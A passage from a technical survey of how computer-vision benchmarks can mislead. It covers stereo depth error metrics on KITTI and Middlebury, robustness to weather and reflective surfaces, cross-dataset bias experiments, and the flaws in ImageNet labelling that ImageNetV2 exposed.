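Geiger and colleagues chose the 3-pixel threshold to allow for nearly all errors in the calibration and the laser. Its cost in metres depends on distance. KITTI's cameras recorded images 1,392 pixels wide with a 90° field of view, which implies a focal length of about 700 pixels. With a baseline of 0.54 m,

$$Z\approx\frac{700\times 0.54}{d}=\frac{378}{d}\ \text{metres}.$$

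A point 30 metres away has a disparity of 12.6 pixels. An estimate of 9.6 pixels still counts as correct, although it puts the point at 39 metres. At 10 metres the same error adds less than a metre, and at 60 metres it nearly doubles the distance, to about 115 metres. For small errors,

$$|\Delta Z|\approx\frac{Z^2}{f\,B}\,|\Delta d|,$$

so the depth error grows with the square of the distance. A method could place every car at 30 metres nine metres too far away and have a perfect score. Today's best methods are much more accurate than that. On KITTI's *Stereo Evaluation 2012*, the leaderboard for the original test images, the leading entries have an average error of 0.3 pixels, or about 0.7 metres at a distance of 30 metres. The average is more informative for a driver, but KITTI ranks methods by the share of bad pixels.

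Calibration errors have a similar effect. If a knock turns one camera by a tenth of a degree towards or away from the other, disparities change by about 1.2 pixels, and a point at 30 metres can appear to be at 33. The distance error also depends on the baseline. On a small robot whose cameras have the same focal length as KITTI's but are 6 cm apart, a disparity error of 1 pixel can make a point at 5 metres appear to be at 5.7. On KITTI's car, the same point would appear to be at less than 5.1. Converting a disparity score into a distance error therefore requires knowing the cameras' focal length and baseline.

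Entries on the leaderboard have little room left to improve. The lowest error rate fell from 4.72% bad pixels in April 2012 to 0.79% by May 2026, when the hundredth entry had 1.23%. KITTI revised the ground truth in 2013, which lowered all error rates slightly, but that explains only a small part of the improvement.

### Middlebury's test of its own assumptions

The Middlebury group moved from posters to more complex scenes by using structured light, in which a projector casts known patterns onto a scene so that software can identify each surface point in both views. This gives accurate ground truth for curved and cluttered objects. Scharstein, Hirschmüller and colleagues (2014), in *High-Resolution Stereo Datasets with Subpixel-Accurate Ground Truth*, report an accuracy of 0.2 pixels on most surfaces. Their 33 scenes, photographed at about 6 megapixels, are all static and indoors.

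The third version of the benchmark, built mostly from these scenes, also relaxes two of the camera assumptions. Its image pairs are imperfectly rectified by default, as they would be with real cameras, and in some pairs the exposure or lighting differs between the two views. Several scenes appear both with and without such a change, so the effect of a single assumption can be measured. The percentages of bad pixels below, at a threshold of 2 pixels, come from three older entries on Middlebury's leaderboard.

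| Method and year of entry | "Australia": perfect / imperfect rectification | "Classroom": same / changed exposure | "Djembe": same / changed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV semi-global matching (2014) | 12.1 / 27.9 | 13.7 / 74.5 | 11.0 / 64.4 |
| SNCC (2014) | 7.0 / 48.6 | 25.7 / 46.0 | 7.3 / 23.1 |
| MC-CNN (2015) | 4.6 / 5.6 | 2.8 / 11.4 | 2.7 / 16.3 |

OpenCV's method compares brightness directly and fails on most of the image when exposure or lighting changes. SNCC uses a correlation that adjusts for overall brightness and contrast. It loses less accuracy when the light changes but is very sensitive to imperfect rectification. MC-CNN learns its matching cost with a neural network trained on images with several exposures and lighting conditions. It has the lowest error rate in every column, but that rate is still six times as high under changed lighting as under equal lighting.

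These comparisons isolate a cause, which the comparison between Middlebury and KITTI could not do, but they cover very few scenes. In "Crusade", a second scene with both versions, imperfect rectification raised the error of OpenCV's method only from 26.3% to 30.3% and made almost no difference to MC-CNN.

Developers can also train models to handle calibration errors. *Hierarchical Deep Stereo Matching on High-resolution Images* describes calibration as harder at high resolution, where the same misalignment covers more pixels, and reports that adding realistic calibration errors to the training images helps.

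As of October 2026, Middlebury no longer accepts new results, although the existing ones are still online.

### One model for several datasets

By the late 2010s, neural networks dominated stereo matching, and developers usually fine-tuned a separate version for each benchmark. A network trained on KITTI's training pairs can learn what roads look like and where the sky tends to be, so its KITTI score is weak evidence of how well it would work in a warehouse.

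The Robust Vision Challenge discouraged this by requiring entrants to use one model, with one set of parameters, on Middlebury, KITTI and ETH3D, a set of greyscale image pairs from indoor and outdoor scenes. Entrants could still train on all three, so the challenge measured whether a model could handle several known settings, but not how well it would do in a new one.

A zero-shot test, in which the model has not trained on the test dataset, comes closer to deployment. In *FoundationStereo* (2025), Wen, Trepte and colleagues trained a large network mainly on computer-generated scenes, including a million new image pairs. They randomised the baseline, focal length, lighting and objects so that the network could not rely on one camera rig or kind of room. The network also uses features from Depth Anything V2, a model that estimates depth from a single image. Such a model can recognise a glass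 door from its frame and surroundings, even where no point on the glass has a reliable match in the other view.

On Middlebury, FoundationStereo's disparity estimates were off by more than 2 pixels at 1.1% of pixels. The figure was 12.6% for RAFT-Stereo, a widely used earlier network trained only on the synthetic Scene Flow dataset. When Wen and colleagues trained FoundationStereo only on Scene Flow, the figure was 5.5%, so both the design and the extra data helped.

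FoundationStereo takes 0.7 seconds to process a KITTI-sized image on a data-centre graphics processor, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 10 metres. In *Fast-FoundationStereo*, Wen, Dewan and Birchfield (2025) made it about ten times faster. They trained smaller components to imitate the originals, removed redundant parts and added 1.4 million real stereo pairs from the internet, which the original model had labelled, to the training data. The table gives their zero-shot results, including those for RT-IGEV, another fast network, trained on the same data as Fast-FoundationStereo.

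| Test set and error threshold | FoundationStereo | Fast-FoundationStereo | RT-IGEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury, 2 px | 1.10% | 2.20% | 7.82% |
| ETH3D, 1 px | 0.50% | 1.22% | 5.05% |
| KITTI 2012, 3 px and 5% | 2.30% | 2.35% | 3.25% |
| KITTI 2015, 3 px and 5% | 2.80% | 3.25% | 4.00% |
| Booster, 2 px | 5.18% | 6.61% | 18.19% |
| Time per image pair | 496 ms | 49 ms | 45 ms |

For KITTI, this table counts a pixel as wrong only if its error exceeds both 3 pixels and 5% of the true disparity. RT-IGEV does much worse than Fast-FoundationStereo on most of the test sets even though both were trained on the same data, so more varied data alone does not explain the improvement.

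"Zero-shot" describes FoundationStereo's test on KITTI less accurately than its tests on the other datasets, because its training data include Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated imitation of KITTI's driving scenes. The model was not trained on any real KITTI images, but its training images showed similar roads from a similar height.

Training on the target dataset still helps. On ETH3D's hidden test images, FoundationStereo had 1.52% bad pixels without ETH3D training and 0.26% with it. A developer who can collect ground truth where the system will be used may therefore get a large improvement over the zero-shot model.

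### Glass and metal

Booster, the last test set in the table, consists of indoor scenes with many mirrors, windows and shiny objects. Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues built it (*Open Challenges in Deep Stereo*, 2022) because the best networks failed mainly on such surfaces. It has dense ground truth for the materials that KITTI's makers deleted, and masks for the most difficult ones.

FoundationStereo has about four times as many bad pixels on Booster as on Middlebury when both are at quarter resolution (5.18% against 1.30%). Earlier networks such as RAFT-Stereo, which has 17.84% on Booster, do far worse. Single-image depth features are one way to reduce these errors, but apparently not the only one. Liu, He and Gong (2026), in *WAVE-Stereo*, trained a smaller network without such features and tested it alongside FoundationStereo under the same conditions. The two scored nearly the same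 on Booster (4.42% and 4.35%), and WAVE-Stereo took 66 milliseconds per image pair, compared with 1,852 for FoundationStereo.

WAVE-Stereo can predict disparities of at most 192 pixels, a limit that testing on Booster does not reveal. Liu and colleagues warn that this is often too small for close objects seen by high-resolution cameras with a wide baseline. With KITTI's cameras, 192 pixels corresponds to a distance of 2 metres, which is close enough for most driving. On Middlebury's full-size images, disparities can reach 800 pixels.

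Zero-shot models also have gaps in their training data. Wen, Trepte and colleagues list the small number of transparent objects in theirs as a limitation. They also replaced any synthetic scene on which an early version of the network got more than 60% of pixels wrong, because they considered such scenes ambiguous. Examples include scenes full of reflections with little surrounding context. Replacing them is a sensible way to stabilise training, but like KITTI's removal of tunnels, it leaves out scenes that occur in deployment, such as those a robot would meet in a lift with mirrored walls.

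### Rain and fog

None of these benchmarks tests bad weather. RobustSpring adds weather effects to stereo images in software, while DrivingStereo, a large driving dataset, has subsets with real rain and fog. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RobuSTereo*, compared 14 networks on these subsets, none of them trained on DrivingStereo. Four of the results, using the same error rule as KITTI 2015, are:

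| Network | Sunny | Cloudy | Rainy | Foggy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMRF | 3.7% | 3.2% | 12.1% | 4.3% |
| Selective-IGEV | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 13.7% |
| StereoAnything | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| RobuSTereo | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 1.6% |

NMRF and Selective-IGEV have similar error rates in sunshine, but NMRF has trouble with rain and Selective-IGEV with fog. Their error rates averaged over the four conditions are 5.8% and 7.0%. An operator in a foggy valley could not tell from these averages that NMRF is a much better choice.

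Wang and colleagues trained their own network, RobuSTereo, using ordinary stereo pairs that an image generator had repainted with rain, fog or snow. The repainting kept the geometry, so the original ground truth still applied. They also gave the network an encoder designed for noisy images. RobuSTereo's error rate was half of StereoAnything's even in sunshine, so the weather training can't explain all of its advantage. Its training data included KITTI, which may have helped it on road scenes generally, whereas most of the other networks had trained only on Scene Flow. The increase in error rate from sunshine to rain is a better measure of weather resistance, and it was about 30% for RobuSTereo and 80% for StereoAnything.

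All these figures are less certain than those for clear weather. DrivingStereo's ground truth comes from a laser scanner, and Wang and colleagues point out that laser scanners work poorly in rain and fog. Some of the measured errors may therefore be errors in the ground truth. The weather subsets also come from different drives, so part of the difference between them may come from the roads.

Large zero-shot models have not removed the problem. In *Asymmetric Dual-Teacher Self-Training for Adapting Stereo Foundation Models*, Liang, Yang and colleagues found visible faults in FoundationStereo's depth maps in bad weather. On foggy images from DrivingStereo, its disparity estimates were off by more than 3 pixels at 2.02% of pixels. They reduced this to 1.12% by training the model further on foggy image pairs without ground truth. A slowly changing copy of the model supplied the target disparities,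 and a faster-changing copy estimated which of them were reliable.

One trustworthiness check shifts the right image by the estimated disparities and compares it with the left. It works only if surfaces look the same from both cameras, so it depends on the same Lambertian assumption as the matching costs of 2002. A second check tests whether the disparities calculated from the left and right images agree, without comparing brightness. The training and test pairs were different but came from the same foggy subset, so the improvement may be smaller in another kind of fog.

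## Cross-dataset tests: training on one benchmark and testing on another

Stereo methods that led on Middlebury did badly on KITTI. Researchers can run the same kind of test on object recognition when several datasets share a class, such as "car". They train one classifier on each dataset and test every classifier on all the datasets. If the datasets were equally good samples of the same visual world, each classifier would score about the same on the other datasets as on new images from its own.

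### Cars in six datasets

In 2011 Torralba and Efros ran this test for cars and people. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet, Caltech-101, a Microsoft collection called MSRC, and two collections of whole scenes, SUN09 and LabelMe. Each car classifier was a standard bag-of-words method trained on 500 images with a car and 2,000 without. A test run had 50 images with a car and 1,000 without, so random guessing would give an average precision (AP) of about 5%. Some of the results, averaged over 20 runs, were:

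| Trained on | AP on SUN09 | AP on VOC | AP on ImageNet | AP on Caltech-101 | Mean away score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 19.8 | 30% |
| VOC | 10.1 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 7% |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 40% |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% |

The last two columns also include the results on LabelMe and MSRC. Over all six datasets, AP averaged 53.4% when training and testing used the same dataset and 27.5% when they used different ones. Torralba and Efros point out that such a drop would move the winner of a VOC contest down among the worst entries. For detection, which also requires locating the car, the averages were 72.4% and 44.8%.

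### Why a small drop can mislead

The drop is the difference between the home score $S$ and the mean away score $M$, as a share of the home score:

$$\text{drop}=\frac{S-M}{S}.$$

VOC's drop of 7% is small partly because the VOC classifier scored low on VOC itself. VOC's cars are hard to recognise, and the classifier scored higher on ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC. The Caltech-101 classifier scored 96.9% on its own dataset, so its score would have dropped by 66% even if it had matched the VOC classifier's score on other datasets. For people, the VOC classifier's AP was 20.7% on VOC and 27.1% on other datasets, a drop of −31%.

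In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) object that a 75% relative drop means something different when the score on the training dataset is 100% than when it is 25%. They propose a measure based on $S-M$, the score on the training dataset minus the mean score on the others, which is 2.6 points for VOC and 70.2 for Caltech-101. This helps, but the scores still come from different test images, some much easier than others.

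Reading down a column of the table avoids this problem, because the test images stay the same. On VOC's images, the classifier trained on VOC scored 35.2% and the five others averaged 22.7%, which is 36% lower. On SUN09's images, the equivalent gap was 62%. VOC therefore looks much less interchangeable with the other datasets than its 7% drop suggests, although the classifier trained on ImageNet did as well on VOC's cars as the one trained on VOC.

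### Four sources of bias

Torralba and Efros also trained a classifier to name the dataset a photograph came from. With 1,000 training images from each of twelve datasets, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added images. Some of this is unsurprising because some datasets contain mostly city streets and others mostly countryside, so they repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier still named the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Caltech-101 had mostly side views of cars, ImageNet had many racing cars, VOC showed cars from unusual angles, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

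Torralba and Efros suggest four sources for such differences. Selection bias comes from how images are chosen, such as when a keyword search returns mainly one kind of scene. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits, such as putting the object in the middle. Torralba and Efros found that almost all the mugs in a Google image search had the handle on the right. Label bias comes from vague category boundaries, so one annotator writes "grass" where another writes "lawn". Negative-set bias comes from the images that don't contain the class. A car classifier, for example, learns what isn't a car from a few thousand of these negatives, which have to represent everything else in the world.

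### Changing only the negatives

To measure negative-set bias separately, Torralba and Efros trained a car detector on each dataset, then tested it on cars from that dataset and negatives from all six. They kept the number of negatives the same so that only their content changed.

| AP for car detection | SUN09 | LabelMe | VOC | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home negatives | 67.6 | 62.4 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 97.7 | 74.5 |
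| Negatives from all six | 53.8 | 51.3 | 47.1 | 65.2 | 97.7 | 70.0 |

AP for cars fell by 16% to 20% on SUN09, LabelMe and VOC, and by 15% to 22% in the same test with people. The detectors mistook some of the unfamiliar backgrounds for cars, although the cars themselves were no harder to detect than before. A detector's score on its own benchmark can therefore overstate how well it will work in new surroundings, even if the objects stay the same. Torralba and Efros attribute ImageNet's result to the variety of its negatives, and consider Caltech-101 and MSRC too easy for the change to matter. Each test run contained only ten positive examples, so small differences such as MSRC's may be noise.

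### Are the datasets or the methods to blame?

Torralba and Efros accept that these results are partly due to the recognition methods of 2011, since people also learn to see in a limited environment and cope well elsewhere. But they argue that no reasonable method could learn from rear views of racing cars that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car.

Better methods can almost close the gap between datasets for one class and leave most of it for another. Tommasi and colleagues replaced hand-designed image features with features from a neural network trained on ImageNet. They trained classifiers on MSRCORID, a Microsoft collection that focuses on single objects, and tested them on ETH80, which contains laboratory photographs of toys. Average precision rose from 9.7% to 93.8% for cars, but only from 2.4% to 10.4% for cows.

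Differences in the negatives, the images without cows, explain much of the remaining gap for cows. With the new features, the classifier trained on MSRCORID scored 14.1% when it had to pick out VOC's cows from VOC's other images. It scored 69.4% when Tommasi and colleagues replaced those other images with negatives from MSRCORID. The classifier had ranked many of VOC's negatives above the cows, a failure that a test with only MSRCORID negatives would have missed.

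More training data can also make up for a mismatch between datasets, but it takes a lot. Torralba and Efros calculated how many training cars from one dataset would raise AP as much as one car from another. No car from another dataset was worth as much as one from the dataset being tested. On VOC, a LabelMe car was worth 0.26 of a VOC car, an ImageNet car 0.40 and a Caltech-101 car nothing. Matching VOC's 1,250 training cars would therefore take about 4,800 from LabelMe. They estimated that raising AP by about 10 points would take ten times that number, roughly 50,000.

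### Naming the dataset again, with web-scale data

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming test on datasets meant to be large and varied. Their main test used YFCC (100 million photographs from Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the web) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from the web). After training on a million images from each, a neural network named the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse the training images without a time limit. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

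As a control, Liu and He divided random YFCC images into three artificial "datasets". A network could memorise which set each training image belonged to, but did no better than chance on new images. The success on the real datasets must therefore come from differences between them. Across all 20 ways of choosing three out of six large datasets, accuracy in identifying an image's dataset ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%.

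Liu and He also tested how well networks trained on one dataset transfer to the others. Because the six datasets have no common set of labels, Liu and He trained networks to match two altered copies of the same image, which needs no labels, and compared the losses (lower is better). On each dataset, the network trained on that dataset had the lowest loss, though sometimes by very little. On DataComp images, the network trained on DataComp had a loss of 1.772. A network trained on LAION, which comes from the same web archive, had a loss of 1.787, and one trained on YFCC had 2.668. A network trained on equal parts of all six datasets, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average loss. These losses show that the datasets still differ, but they don't measure how many objects a recogniser would get wrong.

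### Differences in content and in processing

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tested which features of an image reveal its source dataset. They removed different information from the images and trained a new network each time. Accuracy was 82.0% on the original images and 73.2% on object outlines alone. Even when each image was reduced to its average colour, accuracy was 48.5%, partly because YFCC's photographs are darker. A language model given only one-sentence captions, written by another model, reached 63.8%. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has more products and graphics on plain backgrounds. Zeng and colleagues think DataComp's filter, which favoured images similar to ImageNet's, may be one reason.

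Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of networks' accuracy at identifying which dataset an image came from is due to image size. Networks usually receive images at one fixed size, and enlarging a small image leaves different traces from shrinking a large one. When the researchers gave three trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. Shrinking all the dataset images to the same small size before enlarging them reduced one network's accuracy from 84% to 71%. The researchers also sorted images into three groups by visual content, without using the dataset names, and the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time.

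This is good evidence that resizing traces inflated the 84.7%, but 47% probably understates the difference in content, because sorting finds the most prominent groups in the images and two datasets can differ in content without forming separate groups. Captions alone, which contain no pixels, were enough for 63.8%.

A difference between datasets matters for deployment if it affects the task. Saleknia and Sabokrou used software to make sharper copies of DataComp images, and a network learned to tell the copies from the originals with 95% accuracy, although both showed the same objects. A car detector might work equally well on both. High accuracy at telling datasets apart is therefore weaker evidence of a deployment problem than a drop in performance on a transfer test.

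Processing traces become a problem when they are correlated with the classes. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 networks that turn images into general-purpose features. Many features contained traces of compression, resizing and camera type, which could improve or worsen class predictions depending on how the traces were correlated with the classes. In one version of CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and text, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same kind of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 53% for the least affected of six networks.

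Such signatures can be strong in medical images. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025), a network identified which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from with 99% accuracy, and did almost as well when only the lungs and heart were visible. It seems to have relied mainly on brightness and texture. If one collection has more cases of a disease than the others, a model trained on all four could improve its diagnostic score by recognising the collection, which would not help at a new hospital.

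### One word for different things

A model's score on a second dataset can also fall because the two datasets label the same things differently. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) gives the example of Ford F-Series pickups, which are labelled as cars in the Argoverse driving dataset but sometimes as trucks in nuScenes, another driving dataset. One of two datasets compared in *ParisLuco3D* (2023) labels bike lanes as road, while the other labels them as pavement. According to *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025), the single class "vehicle" in Waymo's dataset covers five classes in Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes. In these cases the correct label for the same image changes, so they are not covariate shifts. A detector that labels a pickup as a car may be scored as right on one benchmark and wrong on the other, even if the difference doesn't matter to a driver.

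Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues tried to separate label differences from image differences in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026). They trained the same type of detector on two general datasets, COCO and Objects365, and two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K. They first scored only the classes shared by the training and test datasets, then converted each predicted label to the most similar label in the test dataset, with similarity measured by CLIP. The percentages below are AP averaged over several IoU thresholds, which is stricter than VOC's rule. Training and test sets are identified here by the headings of the results tables, because the paper's discussion sometimes swaps them.

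| Trained on | Tested on | Home AP of the test dataset | Away AP, shared labels | Away AP, converted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects365 | COCO | 37.6 | 28.6 | 32.2 |
| COCO | Cityscapes | 40.2 | 20.6 | 23.5 |
| Cityscapes | COCO | 37.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| BDD100K | Cityscapes | 40.2 | 27.5 | 28.7 |
| Cityscapes | BDD100K | 29.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Converting the labels never added more than 3.6 points, so different names for the same object explain only a small part of most gaps. But conversion can't correct for a word that datasets define differently, such as "car" in Argoverse and nuScenes. The same-dataset scores also cover all of a dataset's classes, while the cross-dataset scores cover only the shared ones, so the gaps are inexact.

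The results also depend strongly on direction. The BDD100K detector kept about two thirds of the home AP on Cityscapes, while the Cityscapes detector kept less than a tenth on BDD100K. BDD100K includes night, rain and snow, which may explain why training on it transfers better. But *Bridging Annotation Gaps* counts about 70,000 training images in BDD100K and 3,000 in Cityscapes, so the advantage may come partly from having more training data.

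### What the datasets have in common

Most cross-dataset tests share this uncertainty about causes. The negative-set experiments are an exception because they replaced only the negative examples. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet use new photographs for existing ImageNet labels, which leaves fewer possible causes for a drop in accuracy.

Cross-dataset tests also miss any bias that all the datasets share. Torralba and Efros were surprised by such large drops between datasets that came mostly from the same source, the internet. They acknowledge that measuring a dataset's bias properly requires comparing it with the real visual world, which would take another dataset that might also be biased. All six of Liu and He's datasets also come from the web. People rarely upload pictures taken from ankle height under a table, so a classifier for a cleaning robot could transfer perfectly between all of these datasets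 and still fail on the robot's own camera.

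## New test images for old labels: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and natural distribution shift

ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet provide new photographs for ImageNet's classes. ImageNetV2 repeated the original collection procedure as closely as possible, while ObjectNet asked people to photograph household objects in unusual positions. Both test natural distribution shift, in which new photographs differ from the old ones without being altered by software. Models lost accuracy on both, but part of the loss comes from how ImageNet's photographs were labeled.

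### How ImageNet's photographs got their labels

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the ImageNet team collected and labelled images in two stages. The team first searched the web for each class, using its name, its synonyms and the name of its broader category. For "whippet", they also searched for "whippet dog". They gave every image they found the searched class as its proposed label. Then workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked at a grid of these images and selected all that contained a whippet. An image entered the dataset if a convincing majority selected it.

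"Does this image contain a whippet?" is a leading question because it offers no alternatives, and the workers did not know what the other classes were. Someone who is shown one breed of terrier and asked whether it is another will often say yes, and ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds. The workers could filter out obvious mismatches but were unlikely to catch the search engines' subtler mistakes.

Tsipras and colleagues showed workers 10,000 ImageNet images and asked whether each of several possible labels applied. For nearly 40% of the images, the workers accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's own. They accepted far fewer labels when they saw the options side by side and had to choose among them.

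The procedure also gives a single label to scenes with several objects. More than a fifth of the 10,000 images showed objects from two or more classes, and in nearly a third of these, most workers thought the main object was one other than the labelled one. For example, in a photograph labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, the military uniform may be more prominent.

Models can learn which of several correct answers ImageNet tends to record. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) calculated how often a model would match ImageNet's label if it recognised every object and named one at random. The rate was 29.9% for "desktop computer", whose photographs usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student, one of the best models of 2020, matched the label 71.1% of the time. Its advantage over a random choice comes from regularities in ImageNet's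 collection, and there is no reason to expect the same regularities from the users of a system in an office.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 images on which researchers usually test ImageNet models. Seven trained annotators, with suggestions from models, drew boxes around the objects that stood out. The team found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed more than one ImageNet class, and 3.8% showed none.

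The new labels change some scores much more than others. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 91.3% with the old labels and 91.4% with the new ones, excluding images with no listed class. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. On single-class images whose old label was wrong, GPT-5.4 was correct 46.1% of the time and EVA-02 35.6%, although EVA-02 scored higher overall. EVA-02 probably repeats some of ImageNet's mistakes because it learned from labels produced by the same procedure.

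Careful relabelling does not settle every case. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new labels with those of Beyer and colleagues and found that the two sets agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label is right. Guo also examined the 1,892 images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict in the new labels, 61% had a wrong original label, so most were labelling errors rather than hard pictures. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) had already found that about half of the best models' remaining mistakes on ImageNet were not genuine mistakes.

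### ImageNetV2: repeating the collection

By 2019, researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same ImageNet images, so they might have picked models that suited those images without being better at recognition in general. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took the images from Flickr, from about the same period as the originals, and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same labelling task. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it as an example of the class is its selection frequency. The researchers drew ten images per class so that the selection frequencies matched ImageNet's, then removed mislabelled images by hand.

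Every model was less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original images, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With five guesses per image, it fell from 96% to 90%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) estimated that a person's error rate on the original images was 5.1%, about half the model's 10% on the new ones. Sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point either way, too small to explain the drop.

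If researchers had tuned their models to the old test images, the newest models should have gained least on the new ones. In fact they gained slightly more. With accuracies in per cent, the results lie close to the line

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}-20.2.$$

A model that scores 60% on the old images scores about 46.4% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% drops to about 68.6%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern with new images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, where accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points. These results rule out overfitting that grows from one generation of models to the next. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting could still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

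Slightly harder images would be enough to produce such a line. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each classifier has a skill $s$ and each image a difficulty $\tau$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

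$$\text{acc}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Harder images raise $\mu$, which lowers the number in the brackets by the same amount for every classifier. If that amount is 0.36, an accuracy of 80% falls to 68.5% and an accuracy of 60% falls to about 46%, which almost exactly matches the measured line. The classifiers stay in the same order, and the better ones lose less accuracy.

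### Why the new images were harder

Recht and colleagues drew two further test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, using different rules.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Match ImageNet's selection frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
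| The ten most-selected images per class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain Flickr photographs whose labels the researchers had checked, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them. That gap is about as wide as the range in accuracy among all the convolutional networks they tested that came after AlexNet, which won the ImageNet challenge in 2012. A model's accuracy on "Flickr photographs of whippets" therefore depends on how clear a photograph must be to be included.

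ImageNet's images had an average selection frequency of 71% in this experiment, so ImageNetV2 appeared to match it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the two datasets did not really match. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people in general would select an image. ImageNet's images had already passed a filter, while most of the new candidates had not. A candidate selected by eight of ten workers is therefore more likely to have scored that high by chance than an ImageNet image with the same count.

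In a simplified version of their argument, the true selection frequencies follow the distribution $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ for the candidates and $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$ for ImageNet. Matching with $n$ workers per image then gives a mixture of the two:

$$p_{\text{V2}}=\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{candidates}}.$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 71% of the new set has the intended distribution and 29% is no clearer than the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, that 29% falls to 9%.

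Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for this difference and for the remaining noise, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

This correction helps explain the drop, but it doesn't make the models more reliable. Recht and colleagues had also suspected that the new images were harder, and Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the extra difficulty to a flaw in the matching. Models still lost about 8 points because the photographs were a little less clear to annotators, and a model in use has to handle unclear pictures too. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, five people who had trained on the 1,000 classes were equally accurate on both sets, while every model did worse on the new one.

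Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute the lower accuracy on ImageNetV2 to the scoring rule instead. By their count, about 48% of ImageNetV2's images and 16% of ImageNet's have more than one valid label. Across 315 models, accuracy dropped by 6 to 14 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 when only the official label counted, and by 0 to 11 points when any valid label did. With any valid label accepted, 78 models dropped by less than one point.

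However, the extra labels for the two sets come from separate projects. Beyer and colleagues supplied those for ImageNet, while those for ImageNetV2 come from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). A project that accepts more labels per image makes its test set easier. Anzaku and colleagues themselves cite *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, whose labellers worked on both sets and found multiple valid labels for 30.0% of sampled ImageNet images and 34.4% of sampled ImageNetV2 images. That difference is much too small to explain most of the drop.

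The dates of the photographs may also affect accuracy, though this is conjecture. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) points out that ImageNet's images all predate 2012, while some of ImageNetV2's are from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing quickly. In ImageNetV2, for example, people pose at dining tables more often.

### ObjectNet: household objects in unusual positions

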